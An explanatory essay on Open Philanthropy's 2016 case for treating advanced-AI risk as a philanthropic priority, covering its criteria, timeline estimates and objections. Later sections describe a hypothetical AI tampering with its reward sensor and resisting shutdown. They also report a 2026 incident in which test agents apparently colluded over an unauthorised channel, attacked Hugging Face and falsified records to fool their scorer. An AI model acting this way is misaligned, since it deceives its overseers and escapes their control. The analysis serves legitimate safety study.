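# The 2016 Case for Making Risks from Advanced AI a Top Philanthropic Priority

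## What Open Philanthropy announced in May 2016

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which advises wealthy donors on grants, decided to make potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the project, explained why that May in two long posts on its website. He thought that AI might transform the world within a few decades as thoroughly as the industrial revolution had. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but he saw a chance of catastrophe and found few people preparing for it. He did not think the risks he described applied to the AI of 2016.

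The project grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator Karnofsky had also co-founded, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), the project became an independent organisation in June 2017, so in May 2016 its staff were still separating it from GiveWell. It took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

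### Three criteria and a taste for long odds

Before choosing grants, the project's staff chose causes, their term for problem areas such as biosecurity or farm animal welfare. They compared causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little attention and money others already give it), and tractability (how much extra funding can help).

Lead poisoning, an example from Coefficient Giving's 2025 announcement, meets all three criteria. It is important because around 1 million deaths a year are attributable to lead, a toll similar to that of tuberculosis or malaria. It was neglected because philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it before 2024, less than 1% of the funding for either disease. It is also tractable. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the country's food safety authority acted,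 and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

A funder can measure most of this for lead, but nobody could for AI risk, so a funder has to rely more on the criteria there. Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy later described them as stand-ins for expected cost-effectiveness, not separate goals, for use when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone (Oehlsen (2024), *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*). A cause need not excel on each of them. Coefficient Giving, the funder, writes in *Strategic Cause Selection* that over the past decade it has come to give importance significantly more weight than the other two. The AI decision was an early example, since Karnofsky had the most doubts about tractability but let the size of the problem outweigh them.

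The other idea behind the decision was hits-based giving, which Open Philanthropy explained in an essay of that name in April 2016. Suppose one grant of $1 million would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while another of the same size has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of the risky grant is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, so Open Philanthropy regarded the two as equally good. It was willing to fund work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the possible success was large enough, since a few large successes could make up for many failures.

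The essay's historical examples include Katharine McCormick, whom one historian credits as the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, and the Rockefeller Foundation, which supported the crop research that led to the Green Revolution. Both efforts succeeded, and Open Philanthropy conceded in a footnote that survivorship bias was possible, though it doubted that there were very many comparable projects.

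A funder who gives in this way does not wait for strong evidence or expert agreement, and does not expect to justify every decision fully in writing. This matters for the AI case because Karnofsky's view of how soon powerful AI might arrive rested on many private conversations that he could not publish. This way of giving also makes the decision hard to judge by results alone, because a good bet can fail and one lucky grant would not prove that the reasoning was sound. It is fairer to ask whether each step of the argument was reasonable given what Karnofsky could know, and how well each step has held up since.

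### The documents and their dates

The first document in the series is GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, published in August 2015. It is a "shallow overview", GiveWell's term for a study on which staff spend a fixed amount of time and which they do not vet to their usual standard. GiveWell examined what the problem was, what a philanthropist could do about it, and who else was working on it. It found the risks highly uncertain but plausible, and concluded that the potential stakes were large enough to favour preparing for them. It did not rank the cause against others. It also left open how soon advanced AI might come, and whether deliberate misuse was a bigger danger than loss of control over an AI system. Open Philanthropy hosts the same text on its own site as *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with a note that its thinking has since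 changed.

Open Philanthropy made its decision public on 29 April 2016, a week before the two posts that defend it. In the project's annual plan, *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky named AI risk a major priority and promised to explain why.

Open Philanthropy's list of publications dates both of Karnofsky's May posts to 6 May 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) is the one to read first, since it refers to the other as a future post. It discusses what kind of AI a funder should care about and when it might arrive, and deliberately leaves the risks aside. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* uses the three criteria to argue for making the risks a priority, sets out plans for the year and lists Karnofsky's own reservations. It has the same main title as the 2015 report,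 so the two are easy to confuse.

The main post was updated once, on 24 June 2016, to link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on technical research questions. Karnofsky also promised in the post to describe how his views had changed over the years, which he did on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*.

### The size and kind of the commitment

Karnofsky called the decision a larger "bet" than the project was making on any other focus area that year, because it committed the time of senior staff, which he considered scarcer than money. Daniel Dewey, who had worked at two institutes concerned with the long-term risks of technology, would work on AI risk full-time. Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who normally worked across causes, would also spend significant time on it.

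This was a large commitment for a small organisation. At the start of 2015 only six people spent more than half their time on the project, and the team had roughly doubled since then, so the plan drew two senior people from a staff of about a dozen. Karnofsky expected it to displace a lot of other work, leaving less capacity for choosing other causes, estimating cost-effectiveness and improving the project's public writeups. The project set no goal for scientific research in 2016, partly because its senior generalists would be busy with AI.

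Open Philanthropy's plan for 2016 included at least $10 million in grants for each of criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, but gave no figure for AI. Karnofsky wrote that the project would not necessarily recommend a large amount for AI. He saw few grants that staff could investigate and recommend with little work. Ordinarily he would have counted that against a cause, since the project was short of staff relative to funds. He made an exception for AI because he thought a year of attention from senior staff would put the project in a much better position to find outstanding grants later. He committed to a formal review of progress in about a year.

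He hoped eventually to fund existing organisations that worked on AI risk, technical research on preventing accidents, and independent analysis of strategy and policy. He also wanted to fund fellowships and similar programmes, to increase the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks well.

Before publishing, the staff discussed the plan with AI researchers outside their own circle and made a particular effort to find sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected and took this as slight encouragement. The evidence is weak because, by his own account, several prominent researchers he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the subject.

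### What "transformative AI" means

Most of the argument depends on the term "transformative AI," which Open Philanthropy made up for the purpose. In the background post, Karnofsky defined it, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose these reference points because he was asking whether any cause could lead to something similar to the largest changes in history. He thought most causes could not.

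Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to become the most significant driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
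- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or more than 50% of total world wages, or both.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the most significant driver of such a transition itself.

The description based on jobs and wages is the easiest to apply, since an economist could in principle check it on the day the systems appeared. The descriptions based on a historic transition can only be applied in hindsight, because nobody can be sure what drove a transition until it is well under way. Karnofsky admitted that the detailed definition was still far from precise, and that neither it nor the rough definition strictly implied the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely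 meet the rough one too.

Writers on the future of AI already had several terms for very capable systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, used that word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Karnofsky quoted Wikipedia's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. In the 2015 report, staff had used a less demanding notion, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

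All three terms compare machines with human abilities across a broad range. Karnofsky was interested in AI's effect on the world, so his own term is mostly less restrictive. A system that met any of the other definitions would probably be transformative, but a transformative system could lack most human abilities. His examples include an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, while being poor at much else. His definition does not require consciousness or emotions.

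Karnofsky gave two reasons for defining transformative AI so broadly. First, narrower systems might bring benefits and dangers that differ from those of a superintelligence and deserve attention in their own right. Second, if there are many routes to transformative AI, and not all of them require machines to replicate most of what a human brain does, then transformative AI is more likely than AGI to arrive within a given period. Doubting that AGI is near is therefore not enough to refute his forecast. However, the broad definition also includes systems to which some fears about AGI do not apply. He acknowledged that a globally catastrophic accident was plausible only with certain kinds of transformative AI.

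### The argument, step by step

Karnofsky did not number his premises, but his case comes down to five.

1. **The stakes are extremely high.** There is a real chance, which he put at no less than 10%, that transformative AI will arrive within 20 years. If people misuse it, or if it is involved in a major accident, the result could be a global catastrophe, meaning harm large enough to damage human civilisation worldwide.
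2. **The problem is highly neglected.** AI research is a large and growing field, but little of it aims to reduce these risks. The few organisations that do focus on them have little contact with mainstream machine learning, and large private funders are scarce.
3. **Useful work is available now.** Researchers can already study technical problems that bear on accidents. Karnofsky also believed, more tentatively, that analysts could do useful work on strategy and policy. Even if none of this early research proved essential, it could build up a group of people ready to deal with the risks later.
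4. **Philanthropy is suited to the task.** Donors can support a field steadily for many years while it grows, and can accept long odds and slow returns.
5. **The harms are manageable.** A careless funder could encourage alarmist press coverage, provoke premature regulation or turn AI researchers against the whole subject. A funder with good connections both to those researchers and to the people most worried about long-term risks can avoid much of this by seeking advice widely before it commits to major grants.

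He concluded from these that Open Philanthropy should give the cause high priority at once. In a footnote to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he considered a few other causes comparably important but none more important.

The case depends on some premises more than others. Karnofsky had long worried that work on such a distant technology might be futile, and in 2016 he still claimed only "a reasonable amount of potential" for it. He considered that enough because the stakes were so high and so few people were working on the problem. He would have kept AI risk as a focus area even if he had seen a negligible chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but with lower priority. High stakes cannot compensate in the same way if the premise about harm is wrong, because if funding AI safety made a catastrophe more likely, higher stakes would make the mistake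 worse.

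## How the case for extreme importance was built

Before turning to AI, Open Philanthropy's staff had tried to compare causes in US policy by importance. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky measured importance by the humanitarian benefit that a small, medium or large "victory" would bring. The staff made rough estimates for many causes, which he thought could separate an enormously important cause from a reasonably important or relatively unimportant one, but could support few finer distinctions.

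Karnofsky wrote in the background post that the most ambitious policy changes the project had discussed might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, whereas AI might bring a change as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because he also thought the difference between the best and worst outcomes was very large, he argued that the cause was an outlier in importance, even after discounting for the chance that no such change happens within 20 years.

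Karnofsky thought AI could matter this much because the agricultural and industrial revolutions came largely from new technologies and ideas, which people produced by applying their intelligence. Machines that could do similar work might set off another such change. He answered the objection that such a change is too extreme to expect by pointing out that two have already happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300, and that each arguably made further ones more likely by speeding up innovation and growth. This is a good reply to anyone who calls the idea unprecedented, but it gives little evidence about timing. Two transitions in 10,000 years would imply a chance of about 0.4% in any 20-year period, so a much higher estimate has to come from evidence about AI itself.

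### The chance within 20 years

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would reach the same conclusion. He was highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. Part of his evidence came from surveys, and he found one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom most useful. Leading AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. He distrusted such answers because he thought most respondents gave them off the cuff. He also looked at trends in computing power, which suggested that affordable computers might already match the processing power of a human brain, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years, though he thought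 this was weak evidence of what AI would be able to do. He gave most weight to long discussions with a few researchers about recent progress, especially in deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data), and about the remaining problems. Taken together, their estimates implied a probability of 10% or more.

Forecasters in 2026 still disagree widely about dates, and the main forecasts do not use Karnofsky's definition. In July 2026, the community forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was October 2032, which is inside his window. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among its expert panel, using a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence and assuming that it arrives before 2100. A median of 2050 is compatible with a 10% chance by 2036,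 so neither forecast gives much reason to think his minimum was too high.

### The best and worst outcomes

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm for several reasons. He thought it could improve medical diagnosis, reduce traffic accidents, and speed up both science and the development of sustainable energy. He also believed that economic and technological development had been highly beneficial in the past, often after people had been pessimistic about particular developments. Finally, he expected that when transformative AI was very close, many people would be intensely aware of its benefits and risks and would work to get the best result.

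If AI could do enormous good, a catastrophe that prevented it would be a greater loss, which strengthens the case for funding work on the risks. But if many people will take precautions anyway, a catastrophe is less likely, and a funder who starts early may add less.

At the bad end of the range, he was most concerned about misuse, such as an authoritarian government gaining an enormously powerful technology, and accidents, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He called the potential damage from misuse "nearly limitless" and thought it might be permanent. He was less sure about accidents. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but that the likelihood might still be high enough to matter a great deal. He had found that opinions on this differed greatly, and he could imagine changing his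 mind within a year or so. He gave less attention to unemployment and inequality caused by automation because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

Karnofsky also asked whether anything else could change the world as much in the same period. He considered much better control over the human body and brain, extremely cheap clean energy, radically improved manufacturing, and large shifts in geopolitics or cultural values, along with catastrophes such as pandemics and extreme climate change. He doubted that most of these were much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years. The main exception was pandemics, which were already one of the project's focus areas. He saw AI as a fast-moving field with a plausible path from a few more breakthroughs to transformative systems and no clearly identifiable obstacle. By contrast, he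 could name several difficult steps in growing meat from stem cells, some of which would involve slow experiments and regulatory approval. He also thought that rapid progress in AI might make many of the other developments happen sooner.

But the comparison was uneven. He had spent a fair amount of time on AI over the previous year, with advice from expert friends, while by his own account he had not investigated many of the alternatives to his satisfaction.

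### Working through the comparison with US policy

In the main post, Karnofsky wrote that the stakes were "qualitatively higher" than those of any US policy issue the project had explored. He thought this more than made up for discounting the cause as if it had, for example, only a 10% chance of being relevant in the next 20 years. He did not publish a calculation, so the numbers that follow are illustrative.

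Suppose that a successful reform is worth $300 billion a year. If AI has only a 10% chance of being relevant, at least $3 trillion a year must be at stake to match the reform. That is 4% of world output, rounded to $75 trillion a year. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution could easily make a bigger difference. If the gap between the best and worst outcomes were worth half of world output, its value after discounting for the 10% chance would be $3.75 trillion a year, or 12.5 times the value of the reform.

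That calculation overstates the importance of work on AI risk, because it counts the whole gap between the best and worst outcomes as the benefit. Karnofsky expected a good outcome to be more likely than a bad one even if his project did nothing. Complete success for a funder would mean removing the chance of catastrophe. The value of that depends on how large the chance is, for which he gave no figure, and on how long the damage would last.

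In the table below, the reform lasts 20 years, so it is worth $6 trillion in total. A catastrophe costs half of world output each year it lasts. For simplicity, the figures leave out economic growth and count a dollar the same whenever it arrives.

| Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Chance that it ends in catastrophe | How long the loss lasts | Expected loss | Compared with the reform |
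|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 20 years | $3.75 trillion | 0.6 times |
| 10% | 5% | 200 years | $37.5 trillion | 6 times |
| 1% | 5% | 200 years | $3.75 trillion | 0.6 times |
| 10% | 0.5% | 200 years | $3.75 trillion | 0.6 times |
| 10% | 5% | 2,000 years | $375 trillion | 62 times |
| 1% | 5% | 2,000 years | $37.5 trillion | 6 times |

If the damage from a catastrophe lasted 200 years, AI would be about six times as important as the reform given a 10% chance of transformative AI, but less important given a 1% chance, the figure in which Karnofsky had high confidence. If the damage lasted 2,000 years, AI would be more important at either probability. The result therefore depends more on how long and how severe the damage would be than on the 10% estimate. Raising the chance of transformative AI from 10% to certainty multiplies AI's importance by at most ten, while there is no such limit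 on how long the damage might last. Someone who thinks civilisation could suffer permanent damage and cares a great deal about future generations will put AI ahead at almost any reasonable probability. Someone who counts only the next few decades could prefer the reform.

The result also depends on which policy cause is used for comparison. GiveWell's staff estimated that the immigration bill the US Senate passed in 2013 would be worth low hundreds of billions of dollars a year to future migrants, according to Open Borders, a site that discusses the case for freer migration. But Karnofsky's *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* cited academic estimates that a sufficient increase in immigration could create value equal to about 50% of world output. Open Philanthropy's *Issue writeups for Nov 10 meeting* cited the economist Michael Clemens's estimate of potential gains in the tens of trillions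 of dollars a year. It also estimated that the Great Recession had cost the world economy more than $10 trillion in lost output, which suggests how valuable better macroeconomic policy might be.

According to Open Borders, GiveWell's figure for freer migration was in the low trillions of dollars a year, assuming a tenth as many people would move as under full liberalisation. At an illustrative $3 trillion a year for 20 years, that comes to $60 trillion, more than the $37.5 trillion at stake in AI if a catastrophe lasted 200 years. Comparing an extreme AI scenario with a moderate policy reform therefore makes AI look more important. Karnofsky called the policy calculations "extremely non-robust". His claim that AI outranked every policy issue the project had explored, including migration, is hard to defend unless lasting damage to civilisation counts for much more than lost income.

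### Why 20 years counted as urgent

Karnofsky considered twenty years a short time for a philanthropist to prepare, because he believed that philanthropy had often taken a very long time to produce results, especially when donors mainly supported the gradual growth of organisations and fields of research. If a new field needs a decade or two before it is useful, a funder who waits for clear signs of transformative AI may start too late.

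He was willing to keep the cause even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, which makes sense because it could still arrive later. He thought the expert surveys implied a chance of more than 90% that it would arrive well within the next 200 years, and he had met very few people who thought it highly unlikely within the next few centuries. The 20-year estimate was therefore mainly a reason to spend senior staff time on AI immediately. He was also interested in nearer developments, such as autonomous vehicles and better surveillance, but he believed most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI.

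The 2016 essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar case over a longer timescale. It argues that smarter-than-human AI could deserve serious concern even if it is a century or more away, because the stakes are high and nobody knows how long making it safe will take. Even on highly conservative assumptions, it puts the chance that machines will surpass human intelligence later this century above 15%. Someone who doubted Karnofsky's 10% could accept this weaker claim and still consider the cause important, but would have less reason to hurry.

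### Objections to the estimate

Karnofsky had previously argued, including about AI risk, against investing on the basis of what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, which means acting on a tiny, made-up probability of a vast payoff. But he said his 10% estimate was neither tiny nor made up, because his investigation could have produced a lower figure, for instance if his advisers had found more unsolved problems of more varied kinds. He also said he could tell 10% from lower probabilities. For example, he put the chance that stem-cell meat would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at no more than 5%.

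This is a reasonable defence of the estimate for when transformative AI will arrive, but it does not support any estimate of the chance that transformative AI would end in catastrophe. The comparison with policy is just as sensitive to that chance, and he had only a rough impression of it.

A more serious weakness is that outsiders could not check the discussions Karnofsky relied on most. The technical advisers he consulted most were Dario Amodei, who now leads the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were early in their careers, and they were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do whatever helps others most. With three other early-career researchers, they were writing a document on "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines.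 From their discussions, Karnofsky concluded that the number of such problems was not clearly large, that solutions to many of them might overlap, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. In May 2016 the document was still private, and he left the researchers to decide whether to publish it.

He did not expect the post to convince outsiders, and he said that the surveys and trends alone would not justify his view. He could think of no way for readers to reach his view of the open problems except by becoming experts or forming their own close relationships with experts. He also worried that he was in an "echo chamber", since his advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing one another's views. His conversations with outside researchers were only a weak check on this.

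One of his arguments for the figure is weak. He wrote that he could find no solid justification for a probability below 10%, but also that there was no solid basis for any estimate. If so, the lack of evidence for a lower number does not support a higher one. A careful reader in 2016 could accept from the public evidence that transformative AI within 20 years was possible, but would have had to take the 10% largely on trust.

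Some prominent AI researchers thought the subject was premature. Andrew Ng compared work on preventing "evil" AI to work on overpopulation on Mars and said such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought this might be true of some kinds of advanced AI, but he had found no systematic argument for it.

Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, objected that the popular dystopian view of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). If he was right, accident risks would be smaller than people feared, since a very capable system need not act on its own. Misuse risks would remain, because a dictator can do great harm with a tool that only follows orders.

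Etzioni also published survey data in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, four months after Karnofsky's posts. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a single question to 193 of its Fellows on his behalf that March. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

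Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected this conclusion in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They also argued that nobody ignores the catastrophic risks of climate change just because they are more than 25 years away. In his reply of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data.

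Etzioni's poll is only weak evidence against Karnofsky's estimate. The poll asked about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than transformative AI, and a researcher whose best guess is more than 25 years could still see a 10% chance of an earlier date. But few of the researchers polled expected superintelligence soon, which is a reason not to put much confidence in the earlier surveys.

The survey by Müller and Bostrom also covered the chance of a bad outcome, a number Karnofsky left out. As Dafoe and Russell noted, more than half of the leading researchers who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That is well above the 5% in the table, but the two are not directly comparable, because an outcome can be bad on balance and still fall far short of a global catastrophe.

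## Accident risks as described in 2016

Karnofsky wrote that a catastrophic accident could happen without a malicious user if a system went astray and nobody noticed or stopped it in time. He gave no number for the chance of such an accident.

Karnofsky was mainly worried about goal-directed systems, such as reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. He expected that as these systems became more capable, they would pursue their goals more effectively, but in ways that people would find more surprising and harder to understand.

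Some of the surprises could be harmful. One cause is a gap between the goal programmers intend and the goal they write down. A programmer who wants a website to keep its readers well informed may have to settle for counting clicks, which a system can maximise with misleading headlines. Another cause is a change in conditions. A system learns from a limited range of situations and may behave badly in one unlike them, and Karnofsky understood that many of the most capable systems of 2016 coped poorly with such changes. In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) gave the example of a picture of a panda altered to fool an image-recognition system. Such systems learn to label pictures as people would, but it is not hard to construct pictures that they mislabel in ways no person would.

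Developers might then fail to notice harmful behaviour, because it can look like clever behaviour. Both are unexpected and may score well. Harmful behaviour may also appear only in complicated real-world situations, so a system could pass its tests and fail afterwards. Karnofsky thought reliable prevention might therefore be slow and difficult, and that developers racing to release powerful systems might not take the time. The result could be a "highly intelligent, autonomous, unchecked system" with a bad goal and access to powerful technologies.

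A malfunction in one program falls far short of a global catastrophe, so the argument also depends on the damage spreading. Dewey compared AI with the new energy sources of the industrial revolution, on which most human activity came to depend. If most human activity eventually depends on AI systems, and nobody can make those systems reliably pursue their operators' aims, the systems' mistakes could affect almost everything. Dewey called these "misalignment risks", the name later writers generally use.

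### A system that alters its own reward

Karnofsky gave one example for readers without a technical background. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, had built a system that learned to play Atari video games. It received the game score as its reward, learned which controller movements raised the score, and became very good at many of the games. Inside a game, the only way to get a higher score is to play better.

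A future system that could act outside the game and was good enough at learning might find another solution, which is to change the "sensor" that reports its reward so that it always shows the maximum. The system would then try for as long as possible to stop anyone from shutting it down or repairing the sensor. Karnofsky pointed out that this is a formally correct solution, since the programmers asked for as much reward as possible, but probably not what they wanted.

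He added that the behaviour might not emerge until a system was quite sophisticated and had access to a lot of real-world data. An invented example shows why. Suppose a system earns 100 points a day by doing its job and will run for 100 days, for a total of 10,000 points. Its sensor can show at most 1,000 points a day, so successful tampering on the first day would bring 100,000 points. If the tampering failed, the operators would shut the system down and it would get nothing. When the chance of success is *p*, tampering is worth *p* × 100,000 points on average, which is better than doing the job only if *p* is above 10%.

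A weak system with a 1% chance of tampering successfully does better by working honestly, but a stronger system with the same goal, the same programmers and a 50% chance does better by tampering. Tests on the weak system would show perfect behaviour and reveal nothing about the strong one. Once the tampering has worked, every further day is worth 1,000 points, so the system also has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no fear of death. Philosophers have since developed this part of the argument. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the claim that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways because power helps them pursue their goals.

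The example assumes the system is a planner that cares about the sensor reading and weighs its options in advance. Reinforcement learning may not produce such a planner, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, and a system that never tampered during training may simply have learned to do its job. Karnofsky wrote only that the tampering solution "could become available", and he used it to illustrate a technical research problem in this area.

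### The 2015 report's reasons and doubts

In the 2015 report, staff relied more on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that AI might move very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that this could produce an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflicted with human interests. He illustrated this with two highly simplified stories. In one, an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. In the other, an AI that manages a factory aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips.

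The staff thought neither story was likely to come true, but used both to illustrate a more general failure, in which an agent with a harmless-looking goal seeks huge quantities of resources because resources help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell had expressed similar concerns. He and Bostrom feared that a very intelligent machine would pursue exactly the flawed goal it had, not that it would misunderstand what people wanted, so making it more intelligent would not solve the problem.

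The staff called this argument highly speculative but gave several reasons for finding it plausible. Humans have come to dominate other species, probably because of their intelligence, and often harm them by competing for resources without any malice. Evolution also had little time to improve the human brain after our hominid ancestors, so a fairly small advantage in intelligence may have been enough for humans to become dominant. This suggests that intelligence brings power, but it is weaker evidence of how a more intelligent machine would use that power, because humans did not evolve to serve other animals, whereas developers choose how to train an AI and can test it first.

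Another concern was that an AI system might think much faster than a person and learn as it went, so its abilities could change too quickly for people to manage by trial and error. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe because they understand its materials and know roughly what loads it will carry. Nobody knew how to show the same for a highly capable system that would act in a very wide variety of circumstances.

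The staff also worried about handing tasks to systems that people cannot understand. Their example was the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices in which automated trading played a part. Jacob Steinhardt, one of their advisers, thought people might eventually lose the ability to understand such systems or intervene in them. He thought people who delegated top-level decisions to these systems could then lose control of institutions such as governments. The staff had the impression that machine learning had made much more progress in getting systems to acquire knowledge than in getting them to acquire suitable goals.

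One of the staff's arguments does not work because it counts both possible answers to a question as evidence for the same conclusion. Many well-known researchers had signed a 2015 open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, but the staff were unsure how many of them saw loss of control as a problem worth studying. The staff considered it a reason for concern if the signatories did. They were also concerned if the signatories did not, because they would then take the signatures as a sign that experts were not engaging with the question.

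The staff were more careful in setting out their doubts:

- AI might not act as an agent, which they described as something that identifies possible actions, predicts the consequences, scores them and chooses one of the best. Developers might build powerful tools that only answer questions first, which could change the situation before any dangerous agent existed.
- Narrow systems, for example one that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might transform the world before general ones arrived.
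- Progress might be gradual. Chess programs took decades to go from matching the top few tens of thousands of players to beating every human.
- Being much more intelligent than humans might bring limited benefits, though the staff thought this unlikely.
- A system with a flawed goal might satisfy it harmlessly, by setting its own reward to the maximum.

A year later, Karnofsky presented the last of these as a danger. A system that sets its reward to the maximum and then sits idle is useless but harmless, while one that also tries to prevent repairs could be dangerous. Karnofsky's example is therefore alarming only because the system tries to avoid being shut down, which he assumed and did not argue for.

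### How much Karnofsky claimed

Karnofsky's claims in 2016 were much more modest than Bostrom's stories might suggest. He saw no danger of a catastrophic accident from the AI systems of the time and thought one was not very likely even later. He also acknowledged that preventing one might be relatively easy, in which case early work could look like a poor use of resources in hindsight.

His positive case was that many people in the field, though far from all, were concerned, and that he had found no clear arguments for confidence that the problem would be easy. When the stakes are high, a lack of good arguments for optimism is a sensible reason for a funder to investigate, but it does not establish how likely an accident is.

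In a 2017 talk, Dewey described the disagreement among researchers. Some thought that making AI do what its operators want was so closely tied to making it useful at all that developers would solve both problems together. Others saw many unsolved problems that nobody knew how to approach, and thought work on them was already overdue. Dewey guessed that most researchers were somewhere in between. Nobody in 2016 could have settled the matter by experiment, because there were no capable systems to study.

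### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a harmless case from a decade earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. OpenAI wrote that most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website, but that they have become more complex as models have become more capable.

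In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised channel and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

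The agents' motive matters for comparing the incident with the 2016 argument. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to get the answers, but in their reasoning, the text that a model generates before it acts, they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved that way. The agents therefore looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face in search of clues.

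This is closer to Karnofsky's example than stealing answers would have been, because the agents were trying to corrupt the measurement of their own performance. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions. The ones the investigators found were small trials, in which the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

In other respects the example does not fit. Karnofsky imagined a system that finds the true maximum of its reward, whereas these agents were mistaken about how OpenAI scored them. The real scorer did not check their methods, so they could have earned full marks without attacking anyone. The developers had also included the relevant rule, telling the agents to use only the specified weakness, and the agents knowingly broke it. The example supports Russell and Bostrom's point that the danger does not come from misunderstanding,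 but the flaw seems to have come more from training than from the wording of the goal. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced them.

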